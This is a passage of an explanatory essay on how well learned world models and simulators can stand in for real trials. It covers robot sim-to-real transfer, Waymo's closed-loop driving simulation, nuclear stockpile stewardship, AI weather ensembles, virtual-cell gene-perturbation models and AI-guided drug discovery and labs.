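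Richens and Everitt, of Google DeepMind, prove that any agent that copes well with a wide enough range of changes must have learned a model of causes. For example, an agent might decide how many kettles the shop should stock each time it is told what has changed, such as a discount without a holiday or a holiday without a discount. If it always orders the right number, we can infer from its orders what it expects each change to do. In the proof, Richens and Everitt mix such changes in varying proportions and note where the agent switches from one decision to another. Those switching points are enough to reconstruct the causes and their probabilities. If the agent makes small mistakes, the reconstruction is slightly wrong too.

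The theorem applies only if the agent can cope with changes to every relevant part of its environment and its decisions don't affect that environment. A stock order meets the second condition if it doesn't change how many people want kettles. The theorem suggests that AI systems can learn causes, since any system that adapts this well must already have done so. But it doesn't help an agent that has only the shop's records. Richens and Everitt say that an agent can't learn a causal model if its training data don't determine one.

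A sequel, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), covers agents whose actions do change their environment. It proves that an agent that can reach many multi-step goals must contain a model that predicts the results of its actions. An agent that can handle longer goals must have a more accurate model, but that model may still be poor on rare events. For example, the lid-fitting arm might jam with a probability of 0.5%. Even if an agent does as well as possible on every goal of up to 101 steps, the paper's formula guarantees its estimate of that probability only to within about one percentage point, so a very capable agent could still treat the jam as impossible.

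### How to limit the damage

To find where a simulator is likely to be wrong, engineers often fit several world models to the same data, each from a different random start. The models tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree where they are scarce, so the training program can give a lower score to actions on which they disagree. Similarly, a robot-training method called *HaWMPO* (2026) gives less weight to the parts of a simulated video that look hallucinated. Robot developers also vary friction, mass and other settings at random so that a policy can't depend on one exact value, a technique described in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026). But none of these methods catches a mistake that all the models share; for example, ten models of the shop could all wrongly predict 180 sales from a discount in March.

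Keeping simulated runs short gives errors less time to add up. If a simulator has a 0.5% chance of going wrong at each step, about 7% of 15-step runs will go wrong, compared with almost all runs of 1,400 steps, the length that Kieto used. Most similar systems simulate only 15 to 20 steps at a time, then start again from a state that really occurred. *WoVR* (2026) starts a robot's simulated runs close to the decisive moments of a task, so the world model doesn't have to predict everything before them. Another option is to make a new plan after every real step. *Dream-MPC* (2026) suggests this as one reason its predicted rewards stayed close to the actual ones. But short runs can miss problems that develop slowly. To simulate a kettle handle in its third year, the engineers would have to start from real handles that are already nearly three years old.

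The most dependable remedy is to test the leading candidates in the real world. In the example of the 1,000 handle designs, the design that scores highest in the simulator has a true quality of about 2.3. If the company tested the simulator's top ten and kept the best, it would get about 3.0, close to the 3.2 of the best design in the whole set. Testing ten designs chosen at random would give only about 1.5. These figures assume that the real tests are accurate. If the tests are noisy, the company should test the winner again before relying on the result.

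Yang argues that developers should also use real results to correct the world model, not just the agent, and Kieto's results support this. Kieto kept retraining the world model on the policy's latest real games, held the policy close to the version that had done best in real games, and removed the penalty for deaths. Together, these changes raised the share of real wins from 34% to 70%. In a separate comparison that changed only the world model, the corrected model led to a 58% win rate and the old one to 49%.

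This took about 46,000 real games, most of them used to choose between versions of the policy, so the simulator did not clearly reduce the number of real games needed. The final policy also won only from the favoured side of the map, which always wins when the game's built-in opponent plays itself. Real games were cheap, and the whole project cost a few hundred dollars in computing. A company whose trials are slow or expensive could not correct its simulator this way.

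The shop needs far fewer trials, but another holiday sale would teach it nothing about the discount. It should pick a few ordinary weeks at random, cut the price to $30, and see whether sales move towards 180 or stay near 100.

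## How far can robots and cars learn in simulation?

A robot arm may need thousands of attempts to learn to fit kettle lids, and every real attempt takes time and may break something. In a simulator, thousands of copies of the arm can practise at once. The difficulty is getting the finished policy to work on the real arm.

### From the simulator to the robot

Developers usually begin with *system identification*, which means measuring the real equipment and adjusting the simulator until the two behave alike. Suppose the kettle engineers slide a lid across a bench at 0.5 metres per second and it stops after 0.05 metres. If friction alone slows the lid, its coefficient of friction is

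speed² / (2 × 9.8 × distance)

where 9.8 is the acceleration due to gravity, in metres per second squared. The answer is about 0.26, which the engineers enter in the simulator. When they don't know many of the settings, a computer can try different combinations and keep the one whose simulated movements come closest to the recorded ones. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a check of this kind. The company, which builds world models, sends the same series of movements to a real robot and a simulated one. It then compares the camera images, the motion of the objects and the final result.

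But the next lid may be smoother, and steam may make it slippery. With *domain randomisation*, the simulator picks new values for every attempt, such as a friction coefficient between 0.1 and 0.5, a slightly heavier lid or a dimmer lamp. If *J*(*p*, *v*) is the score that policy *p* gets with simulator values *v*, training looks for the policy with the highest average score, E[*J*(*p*, *v*)], over all the values the simulator might pick. A policy that copes with the whole range should be able to handle the real lid as one more variation.

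A wider range of simulated conditions is more likely to include the real ones, but it also makes the task harder. A grip firm enough for the slipperiest lid may dent the thinnest one, so the policy may not handle any lid especially well. Randomisation also covers only what the engineers thought to vary. If no simulated lid ever sticks to the gripper, the arm won't learn to shake one off.

The last step is fine-tuning, in which the policy trains a little more on data from the real robot. Some developers instead mix simulated and real data from the start. NVIDIA, which makes chips and robot software, reports that adding a large amount of simulated data to a few real demonstrations raised success rates by an average of 38%. Others skip real training data and put the policy straight onto the robot, which researchers call *zero-shot* transfer.

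### Walking is easier to simulate than handling

Policies trained entirely in simulation now routinely work on real walking robots. One policy, trained on about 1,000 computer-generated bodies with two, four or six legs, controlled real robots without further training.

Walking is well suited to simulation because the robot's legs are stiff, its makers know how much the legs weigh and how strong the motors are, and the feet touch the ground at only a few points. Sensors in the joints provide much of the information the robot needs, so the simulator may not have to produce realistic camera images. The robot can also correct a badly placed foot with its next step, which stops small errors from adding up.

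Robots can also learn to walk from real practice. In 2022, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley used a system called DayDreamer to teach a four-legged robot to roll off its back, stand up and walk in about an hour, without a hand-written simulator. The system trained a world model on data from the robot's own movements, and the policy practised inside that model while the robot kept moving. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses DayDreamer as its example of a world model in robotics. The model reduced the real practice needed but didn't replace it, and an hour of real practice is practical.

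Learning to handle objects this way can take far more data. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier project in which Google and Berkeley researchers had seven robots learn from 580,000 real grasps. The trained policy then picked up objects in 96% of attempts.

Simulating those grasps would have been cheaper, but handling objects is hard to simulate well. World Labs points out that engineers may not know an object's exact shape, weight or friction, and that cables, packaging and tools bend in ways that simple models don't capture. When a robot arm pushes a plug into a socket, the cord can bend in many ways, the gripper hides part of it from the camera, and an error of a few millimetres can ruin the attempt. *World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) names the sim-to-real gap as the main limit on using software simulators to teach robots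 to handle objects.

Simulation can differ from the real world even when the simulator has all the rules right. Zhou and colleagues built a test from two computers and less than $400 of other parts. One computer ran an Atari video game. The other ran the agent, which watched the screen through a camera and sent key presses through an imitation keyboard. The game was the same one agents play in simulation, but here the agent had to cope with a camera image and any delay in its key presses.

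When an agent trained to play games in simulation was moved to real equipment, its score fell by 1,160 percentage points, on a scale where human-level play is 100%. It must therefore have been far better than people before the move. An agent trained directly on the real equipment reached about 49% of human level after 10 million steps. But training on real equipment is slow, since the usual amount of practice for these games is 200 million frames, which takes more than 38 days at normal speed.

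### Robots trained on simulated demonstrations

*Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested zero-shot transfer with a newer kind of policy, a world-action model, which predicts both what the robot's cameras will see next and the movements the robot should make. The researchers took a model that had already learned to predict video and trained it on about 800 simulated demonstrations for each of four tasks: lifting a banana, lifting a brick, opening a drawer and putting a strawberry in a bowl. A planning program produced all the demonstrations, and the simulator varied the textures, lighting, camera positions and object positions.

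On a real robot arm, the policy succeeded in 35% of attempts: 5 of 10 with the banana, 5 of 10 with the brick, 2 of 10 with the drawer and 2 of 10 with the strawberry. Diffusion Policy, a standard method, succeeded in 5% of attempts after learning from 10 real demonstrations per task, and in 25% after learning from 50.

The simulated data may not have been better than the 50 real demonstrations. The policy trained on simulated data succeeded 14 times in 40 attempts, and the one trained on real demonstrations succeeded 10 times. That difference could easily be luck, and the two policies were also of different kinds. The experiment does show that this type of model can learn something useful about handling objects without any real demonstrations. But the robot still failed about two times in three, which is too often for factory work, and its policy depended on a video model trained on other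 data.

Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, got much better results by training the simulator on data from a real robot. For each task, one person spent about six hours recording some 600 short episodes of the robot moving objects. The researchers trained a world model on these recordings to predict the next camera image from recent images and the robot's actions. During training they added small errors to the input images, so the model learned to continue from imperfect predictions. It could then run for more than ten minutes without its predictions breaking down.

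A person could now steer a simulated robot and record demonstrations with no mug or rope on the table. The researchers trained policies on 100 demonstrations, either all simulated or all real, and compared their average scores out of 100:

| Policy | Trained on simulated demonstrations | Trained on real demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 87.9 | 90.3 |
| ACT | 76.2 | 73.6 |
| π0.5 | 73.1 | 88.8 |

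The source of the data made little difference for the first two methods, but π0.5, a large model pretrained on data from many robots, did clearly better with real demonstrations. Each real-world result comes from only ten trials per task, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

The simulator also used 600 real episodes to replace only 100 real demonstrations. The episodes are easier to record because the robot doesn't have to succeed at anything. Even so, the simulator saves work only if developers use it many times, for example to train or test several policies.

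The simulator's best use may be testing policies. The researchers ran four kinds of policy, each at different stages of training, from the same 20 starting positions in the simulator and on the real robot. Across four tasks, the correlation between simulated and real scores ranged from 0.85 to 0.99, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship. On three of the tasks, the simulated scores were slightly too high.

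A developer could therefore use the simulator to discard weak policies and save the real robot for the best ones. Choosing between two good policies would be harder. The test included half-trained policies, which are easy to tell from finished ones, and this raised the correlation. All the starting positions also resembled the simulator's training data. Kieto's video-game model passed a test on situations like those in its training data, but then failed in situations that a new policy had learned to reach.

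### Rebuild the task or record the world

Robotics companies disagree about where most of a robot's experience should come from. World Labs wants it to come from simulation. Its engineers record the robot, the objects, the surroundings and some demonstrations of a real task, then rebuild the task in simulation. They vary the lighting, clutter, object positions and physics to produce thousands of versions. The policy trains only on these versions, and the engineers use its failures to decide what to simulate next.

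World Labs shows five such policies working on real robots for an hour each without help. One routes a power cord around a refrigerator and another moves test tubes. These tasks are harder than lifting a banana, and the results suggest that carefully copying a particular task in simulation can close much of the gap. But an hour is a short test. If moving a test tube takes 30 seconds, a robot that fails on 1% of tubes would still have about a 30% chance of finishing the hour without a mistake. The policies may need no real training data, but someone still has to record each task before World Labs can simulate it.

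In a separate test, a robot passed a cube from one arm to the other. World Labs ran each version of the policy 2,000 times in simulation and 100 times on the real robot, and reports that the simulator ranked the versions correctly. The company argues that a simulator only needs to lead developers to the same decisions as real tests, even if it doesn't predict the exact success rate.

Generalist, another robotics company, trains its models on recordings of the real world. It had 270,000 hours of recordings by November 2025 and was adding more than 10,000 a week, according to its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*. By April 2026, it had over half a million hours, from people who wore inexpensive devices on their hands as they worked. Its GEN-1 model learned from these recordings first and then needed only about an hour of robot data for each new task.

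GEN-1 succeeded about 99% of the time at servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. Generalist's previous model averaged 64% on the same three tasks, and a model trained only on the robot data averaged 19%, so the recordings of people helped. GEN-1 also packed more than 1,800 blocks in a row. With a 1% failure rate, the chance of such a streak would be about one in 70 million, so the robot must have been much more than 99% reliable on this task. Generalist says that other tasks it tried did not reach 99%, and that some jobs need a higher rate than that.

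The company has also worked out how much more data might help. If *D* is the amount of data and *L* is the error in predicting the next movement, it finds that

*L*(*D*) = (*D*c/*D*)ᵅ

where *D*c and α are constants that depend on the task. The value of α makes an enormous difference. If it were 0.5, halving the error would take four times as much data. If it were 0.1, it would take 1,024 times as much. A lower prediction error also doesn't translate directly into a higher success rate, although Generalist found that the two improved together on real robots.

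Dyna Robotics (2026) trained a model on more than a million hours of video filmed from people's point of view. The company then needs only a few hours of data to adapt the model to a new robot. It reports that using more video while keeping the later training the same raised the success rate on precise manufacturing tasks from 20% to 80–90%.

The two approaches may yet merge. In August 2026, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reported that a new model could attempt a task after a single demonstration. It averaged 59% on ten tasks, and 83% after brief training on five minutes of data for each. The demonstration could come from a simulator, as CHIP's *Rewolucja w robotyce?* (2026) notes, although the model had seen no simulated data in its main training. A company that has already collected a lot of real-world data may find simulation more useful than one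 that starts with none.

### Is touch the missing data?

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that created the Roomba vacuum cleaner, doubts that recordings like these will give robots human dexterity. He argued in 2025 that hands depend on touch, which video doesn't record. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and engineers have no established way to capture and store their signals. Speech and image recognition advanced rapidly only after decades of work on recording sound and pictures well.

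Newer results suggest that robots can do some delicate work after learning mostly from video. Dyna Robotics says that its model, after learning from video and then 13 minutes of task data, could use a pair of five-fingered hands to twist open a bottle cap. That is still far from human dexterity, and Generalist's experience supports Brooks on the importance of touch. The company says that people who steer a robot remotely work slowly and clumsily, partly because they can't feel the forces on it. People who wear Generalist's devices handle the objects themselves, so touch guides the movements they record.

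Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, is more concerned about the quantity of data. He pointed out in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model, and that robots have nothing comparable. Dyna's million hours come to only about 114 years. At 10,000 hours a week, collecting the rest of the 100,000 years would take roughly 1,700 years.

In a heading of its November 2025 announcement, Generalist replied that robotics is no longer limited by data. Its success rates suggest that robots can become useful before they reach Goldberg's figure. An hour of video also holds different information from an hour of reading, so the comparison between them is rough. But success on a few chosen tasks doesn't show that a robot could do whatever someone asks, the way a language model can attempt almost any question.

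Hours of data may be the wrong thing to count. *The Robot Data Factory* (Haddadin, Laptev and colleagues, 2026) argues that robots lack well-recorded experience more than they lack data. A useful recording shows what the robot did, what happened and why, and a failure can be as useful as a success if the recording shows its cause. Generalist likewise found that the quality and variety of its data mattered more than the amount.

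Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots good enough for real work, and letting them collect data while they do it. He gives the self-driving car company Waymo as an example.

### Waymo's real and simulated miles

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, has more real-world experience than any robot-arm company. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver in five US cities, and they were adding about 50 million every three months, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) puts its simulated driving in the tens of billions of miles, which is at least dozens of simulated miles for every driverless one.

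Driving avoids the hardest part of handling objects, because a car that drives well touches only the road. The difficulty is simulating other people. Everyone in a recording of real traffic behaves like a real driver, but if Waymo's software brakes earlier than the recorded car did, the driver behind won't react and may pass straight through Waymo's car. Waymo therefore relies on *closed-loop* simulation, in which the other road users respond to what its car does. This lets the software learn by trial and error, but how well it learns depends on how realistically the simulated drivers react.

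In February 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a world model that generates these scenes. It builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind, and produces both camera images and the readings of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers. One simulation starts from a real encounter with a car going the wrong way and continues with generated images. The model can also show things the cars have rarely or never seen, such as snow on the Golden Gate Bridge (Ars Technica, *Waymo leverages Genie 3 to create a world model for self-driving cars*, 2026).

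Simulation is very good for practising such events, but it can't show how often they happen. A car's crash rate is

Σ (how often a situation occurs) × (chance of a crash in that situation)

where the sum covers every situation the car might meet. Suppose a car meets a wrong-way driver once every million miles and crashes in 1% of these encounters. That makes one such crash per 100 million miles. A simulator can help estimate the 1%, but the one in a million has to come from real roads. If the true figure is ten times higher, so is the crash rate. A situation that nobody has thought of doesn't appear in the sum at all.

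Real miles are also the only way to find out whether the whole system is safe. El Español reports that Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Those figures are Waymo's own, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, found a similar reduction of 81% over about 50 million driverless miles, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*.

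The same study shows why results from one place may not hold in another. Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough for a person to report to the police was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% above the human rate, though Waymo had driven relatively little there. Deaths are even harder to compare because they are so rare. Americans average a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so even 271 million miles of ordinary human driving would involve only about three deaths.

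Crash rates also leave out some problems. Phil Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) that overall safety figures can understate unusual cases, minor incidents and embarrassing traffic jams. One such jam followed a power cut that put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's software could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes sent a request for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that the answers came late, and cars stood still in the road. A simulation of one car at one dark junction would not have revealed the problem, because it came from hundreds of cars needing the same few workers.

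Waymo can add the power cut to its simulator now that it has happened. In each new city, Waymo still starts with people at the wheel, who map the streets and test the cars before any drive alone. It plans to reach Madrid in 2027 and Toronto in 2028.

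## Can models predict scientific experiments well enough to skip them?

Waymo can compare its simulator with real roads every day. Scientists often use simulation because the real test is slow, expensive or off limits, so they have fewer chances to find the simulator's errors. They can rely on it more when they understand the rules of the system well and can check its predictions often. Nuclear weapons, weather, living cells and new drugs differ greatly in both respects.

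### Nuclear weapons without nuclear tests

The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992. The heads of its three weapons laboratories must still assess every year whether the weapons would work, using supercomputer simulations and smaller experiments. According to *The U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*, by the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the weapons, this work lets the agency certify them with "extraordinary confidence". Simulation has replaced the full-scale test, but it depends on a lot of real evidence.

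Much of that evidence comes from the 1,054 explosive nuclear tests that the United States carried out between 1945 and 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). Programmers compare their calculations with the records of those tests. Newer evidence comes from *subcritical experiments* in tunnels under the Nevada desert. Scientists use high explosives to compress plutonium, in an arrangement that can't start a self-sustaining chain reaction, while X-ray machines take pictures of the metal as it implodes. In *Answers from underground* (Gibson, 2025), Los Alamos physicist Chris Frankle says these experiments are now the only source of ground truth on plutonium under such conditions. The country had run 34 of them by August 2025 and plans to reach three a year by 2030.

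Scientists also use lasers at the National Ignition Facility in California to compress and heat small amounts of fusion fuel, which lets them study the kind of fusion that happens inside a warhead. In 2025, researchers there exposed plutonium samples to intense bursts of neutrons to learn how a missile defence system might affect a weapon.

US weapons laboratories can test a nuclear weapon's parts separately and have records of about a thousand past nuclear tests, but they no longer detonate weapons. But even full tests gave less certainty than they seem to. *Does nuclear stockpile stewardship's science diminish global security?* (Prager and Córdova Carrizales, 2026) quotes George Miller, a former director of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, as saying that there were never enough tests across the full range of conditions to certify a weapon. To be 90% confident, from tests alone, that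 at least 90% of weapons of one type work, a laboratory would need 22 successes in a row, because the chance of that would be just under 10% if only 90% worked (0.9²² ≈ 0.098). It would need more tests to cover older weapons or colder conditions.

Joseph Martz, an engineer at Los Alamos, calls nuclear testing "the world's biggest shortcut". A successful explosion showed that a weapon worked, so nobody had to understand every detail of why. Without tests, the laboratories have had to work out those details, and they probably know more about their weapons as a result.

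The main uncertainty is how the weapons will age. Plutonium's radioactive decay slowly damages the metal from within. JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, reviewed the evidence in *Plutonium Aging* (March 2026). The group concluded that the plutonium is ageing slowly and that the changes so far don't cast doubt on the weapons' present performance. But it also said that reliable predictions about later decades need new experiments, and warned against relying on statistical analysis of old data collected for other purposes.

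Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos, said in 2021 that the laboratories could prove neither that their 40-year-old plutonium cores would fail nor that they would work, and he wanted to make new ones immediately. Nuclear Watch New Mexico quotes him in *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study* (2026) and argues that the JASON findings undercut his case. The group campaigns against new cores, but JASON's conclusion does make the matter look less urgent than Mason suggested. Scientists can age plutonium artificially, but they can't yet examine one of today's cores at the age of 80.

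The end of an implosion is another open question. A 400-foot accelerator called Scorpius should produce images of it from the early 2030s.

The simulations would be least reliable for new designs, because the old tests show how well they predict old designs, and a new design may behave in ways those tests never covered. Prager and Córdova Carrizales, who think the programme fuels an arms race, expect that big design changes could create pressure to resume testing. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said in May 2026 that the government saw no need to test for now, though he acknowledged that the president could still choose to (Salem 2026, *Wright*).

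### Weather forecasts that start again every hour

Weather forecasters also know the basic physics, and they find out within days whether a forecast was right. This has made weather forecasting one of the clearest successes for simulators learned from data.

A conventional forecast begins with measurements from satellites, balloons, ships and ground stations. A computer combines them with a recent short-range forecast to estimate the state of the whole atmosphere, including places nobody measured. Forecasters call this estimate an *analysis*. A physics-based program then solves the equations for moving air to predict what comes next. An AI model learns from decades of past analyses how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another, instead of solving those equations.

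Google's newest model, which Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) describe in *WeatherNext 3*, learned from analyses going back to 1959. It works in steps of six hours. If *x*ₜ is the weather during one step, the model estimates

*P*(*x*ₜ₊₁ | *x*ₜ, *x*ₜ₋₁)

which is the probability of each possible next state, given the last two. The model feeds its prediction back in and repeats this 60 times to reach 15 days. It does the whole thing 64 times with different random noise, which produces 64 possible futures. Forecasters call such a set an *ensemble*. If rain falls in 16 of the 64, the chance of rain is about 25%.

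Errors can grow a lot over sixty steps, especially in a chaotic system like the atmosphere, so forecasters keep restarting from new measurements. The latest global analysis is usually 6 to 12 hours old by the time it is available, so WeatherNext 3 also uses satellite images about an hour old and makes a new forecast every hour. This gives two to three hours more warning of rain than updating every six hours.

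The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs physics-based and AI models side by side. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that the AI models' errors several days ahead are typically 5–15% smaller. Over six weeks in July and August 2026, Google's WeatherNext 3 beat ECMWF's AI ensemble by roughly another 10% in the first week of the forecast, averaged over conditions above the ground. With about the same accuracy, it forecasts six hours further ahead than Google's previous model, which was little more than a year old. Forecasts have traditionally gained about a day of range per decade, or 2.4 hours a year, so progress has roughly doubled in speed.

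Frequent checking also exposes weaknesses quickly. ECMWF's AI models predict the position of tropical cyclones better than its physics-based model, but they tend to underestimate the storms' strength. ECMWF's advisers also noticed a small drop in the skill of several AI models over the 12 months to October 2025, the kind of decline that would go unnoticed in a simulator whose predictions went unchecked for thirty years.

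A more serious worry was that AI models would fail in weather more extreme than anything in their training data. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) re-examine earlier evidence that three AI models underestimated record heat, cold and wind, and did worse the further a record was broken. They point out that those models gave only one forecast at a time. Suppose the record is 42 °C and a day has an even chance of reaching 38 °C or 44 °C. A model trained to minimise its squared error will predict the average, 41 °C, and appear to miss the risk of a new record. An ensemble, which produces many forecasts, would show a new record in about half of them.

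Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore tested four AI ensembles on the heat, cold and wind records set over land in 2022. They beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat and cold at almost every forecast range from two to ten days. For the most extreme records, the AI ensembles' lead on wind shrank, but their lead on heat grew, partly because the physics-based ensemble predicted too many heat records. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) reached the same conclusion about heat and confirmed it with readings from weather stations.

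Whether AI or physics-based models make better single forecasts depends on how they are scored. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) found that physics-based models usually score better if the test includes only extremes that happened, while AI models do better if false alarms count heavily. Physics-based models may still be better at predicting rain in mountains. When Storm Hans dropped up to 446 mm on the southern Alps in 24 hours in April 2025, both of ECMWF's ensembles predicted too little, and ECMWF thought the AI ensemble underestimated the rain by more. One likely reason is that it divided the map into squares of about 30 km, compared with 9 km for the physics-based ensemble.

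Most AI weather models still depend on physics, because they learn from and start their forecasts from analyses that a physics-based program helps produce. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) notes that models built only on raw observations have so far lagged well behind operational forecasts.

Weather forecasting is also easier than many problems because a model only has to predict what will happen if nobody interferes, which is what weather records show. Biologists usually want to know what will happen if they do interfere. That is like predicting the effect of a discount a shop has never tried, which the shop's records can't show.

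### What happens when a gene is switched off?

Most genes affect a cell by making RNA, which the cell uses to build proteins. Biologists count the RNA from thousands of genes to get an *expression profile*, a list of how active each gene is. They can turn one gene down, measure the profile again and see which other genes became more or less active. A method called Perturb-seq does this for many genes in one experiment, using hundreds of thousands of cells.

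A *virtual cell* is meant to predict the result without the experiment. It is a world model that takes the profile of an untreated cell as its state and the gene to turn down as its action, and predicts the new profile. The difference between the two profiles is the treatment effect. Good predictions would be especially useful for cells that are rare or that die outside the body, because biologists can hardly experiment on them.

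The models have to beat very simple baselines. One predicts the same average profile of gene activity whichever gene is switched off. Another predicts the effect of switching off two genes by adding their separate effects, ignoring any interaction between them. If switching off gene A lowers the activity of a third gene by 2 units, and switching off gene B raises it by 0.5, this baseline predicts a fall of 1.5 when both are off.

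In 2025, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders compared simple methods like these with seven deep-learning models in the journal *Nature Methods*. None of the seven beat the simple methods, although five had first been trained on large collections of cell data. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) suggests that adding the effects of single genes works so well because many pairs of genes interact only weakly. This leaves little room for a deep model to improve accuracy by predicting interactions.

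The Arc Institute, a biology research organisation in California, ran a public contest on the same problem that year. It reduced the activity of 300 genes in human embryonic stem cells, measured about 300,000 cells, and released some of the results for training. More than 1,200 teams tried to predict the rest. According to its *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, almost every model had a larger average error than a guess based on the average cell. The models did better at identifying which genes would change and at telling the effects of different genes apart. The winning team said it combined deep learning with ordinary statistics because AI alone did not reliably beat the statistics.

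The contest also illustrated Goodhart's law, since one of its scores rose when a model exaggerated its predictions. *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2*, a blog post by gmdbioinformatics (2025), describes contestants who applied mathematical transformations to random data and sometimes outscored the top models. A regression model first described in 1970 led the table for a while and finished 15th, as its entrants explain in Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025). The rankings alone are therefore weak evidence of who understood cells best.

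Results from 2026 are slightly more favourable to deep learning. *VCBench* (2026) notes that simple methods can get the broad pattern right while making large errors about which genes are affected, and that scores designed to catch these errors can show advantages of deep models. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* introduces a deep model that beats several simple methods, though adding the separate effects remains competitive.

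Predicting effects in a new type of cell is harder. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (November 2026) reports that a linear method called COMPASS outperformed three deep models on this task, including the Arc Institute's State. It also describes a reverse test, in which models had to identify the gene that had caused a given change in a cell. Three models built to predict effects did little better than chance. This is a serious weakness because someone looking for a drug usually knows what change they want and needs to find a way to cause it.

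Entrants in the Arc Institute's 2026 contest had to predict how turning down genes would affect six new types of cell. For each type, they had data only from untreated cells. In *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), the organisers said they would be pleasantly surprised if any model was already good enough to replace laboratory experiments.

AI has done much better with weather than with cells. Weather models learned from close to 100,000 six-hourly snapshots of one atmosphere, with the gaps filled in by physical equations. Biologists have no equations that could do the same for a human cell. They have written a simulator of an entire bacterium by hand, one of the simplest known, but *PRAXIS-VirtualCell* (2026) says such models are hard to extend to more complex cells. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, so there are about 200 million possible pairs to switch off in every type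 of cell. Measuring a cell's RNA also destroys the cell, so nobody can observe the same cell before and after its genes are switched off.

A virtual cell can be useful long before it is accurate, if biologists use it only to choose which experiments to run first. Suppose that switching off any one of 20 genes, out of 20,000, would make a diseased cell healthier. A random sample of 1,000 genes would contain one of them on average. If a model's top 1,000 contained ten, biologists would make ten times as many discoveries with the same number of experiments, even though 99% of the model's picks were wrong. They would still have to run all 1,000 experiments to find out which ten were right.

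### Drugs that a computer helped to design

A drug has to work in a whole person, so even a perfect virtual cell would leave out much of what matters, such as how the liver breaks the drug down. According to the Arc Institute, about 90% of drugs fail in clinical trials, because they don't work well enough or have unintended side effects.

AI seems to help with some of these problems more than others. Madura Jayatunga of Boston Consulting Group and colleagues counted trial results through 2023 for drug candidates discovered with AI. In the first phase, which mainly tests safety, 21 of 24 succeeded, well above the usual rate. In the second phase, which looks for signs that a drug works, 4 of 10 succeeded, which is about the usual rate. Ten trials are too few to estimate that rate precisely, since a true success rate from 12% to 74% could plausibly produce the same result.

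Chemists have tested huge numbers of molecules for toxicity and for how well the body absorbs them, so an AI model has many past results to learn from. But whether blocking a particular protein will help people with a particular disease is often a new question, and it may not be answered until the first trial in patients.

Safer molecules alone would raise the overall success rate only modestly. If 60% of drugs normally pass the first phase and 10% pass every phase, raising the first-phase rate to 88% would raise the overall rate to about 15%, assuming nothing else changed.

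Regulators have started to accept simulation in place of some animal tests. In December 2022 the US Congress dropped the requirement that companies test new drugs on animals before testing them on people. In April 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a plan to phase out animal tests for monoclonal antibodies (a large class of protein drugs) and some other medicines. Companies would instead use computer models that predict toxicity, along with tests on human cells or miniature organs grown in a laboratory.

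This change is limited because drugs are still tested in people, and those trials supply the ground truth. Animal tests were already a stand-in for patients, and many drugs that were safe in animals have harmed people or done nothing for them. A computer model therefore only has to predict human reactions better than animal tests do.

### Laboratories where AI chooses the experiments

Even if scientists can't skip experiments, they may be able to run fewer of them and run them faster. In an automated laboratory, an AI system picks an experiment, robots carry it out, and the system uses the result to pick the next one.

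Choosing tests well can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose the kettle company wants to find a new plastic's softening temperature to the nearest tenth of a degree, and knows only that it is between 50 °C and 150 °C. Trying every possibility could take 1,000 tests. If the laboratory always tests the middle of the remaining range, each result rules out half of it, and ten tests are enough. A simulator that reliably narrowed the range to ten degrees would reduce that to seven. No choice of tests can guarantee an answer in fewer, because a yes-or-no result provides at most one bit of information.

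The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory is an automated laboratory that makes inorganic powders. It starts with compounds that calculations predict to be stable. AI models trained on published papers suggest recipes, robots mix and heat the ingredients, and an X-ray machine examines the product. If a recipe fails, the system uses the result to propose another. In 2023 its developers reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. For six of the 41, every recipe based on the published papers had failed, and the system found a working recipe using the results of its earlier attempts.

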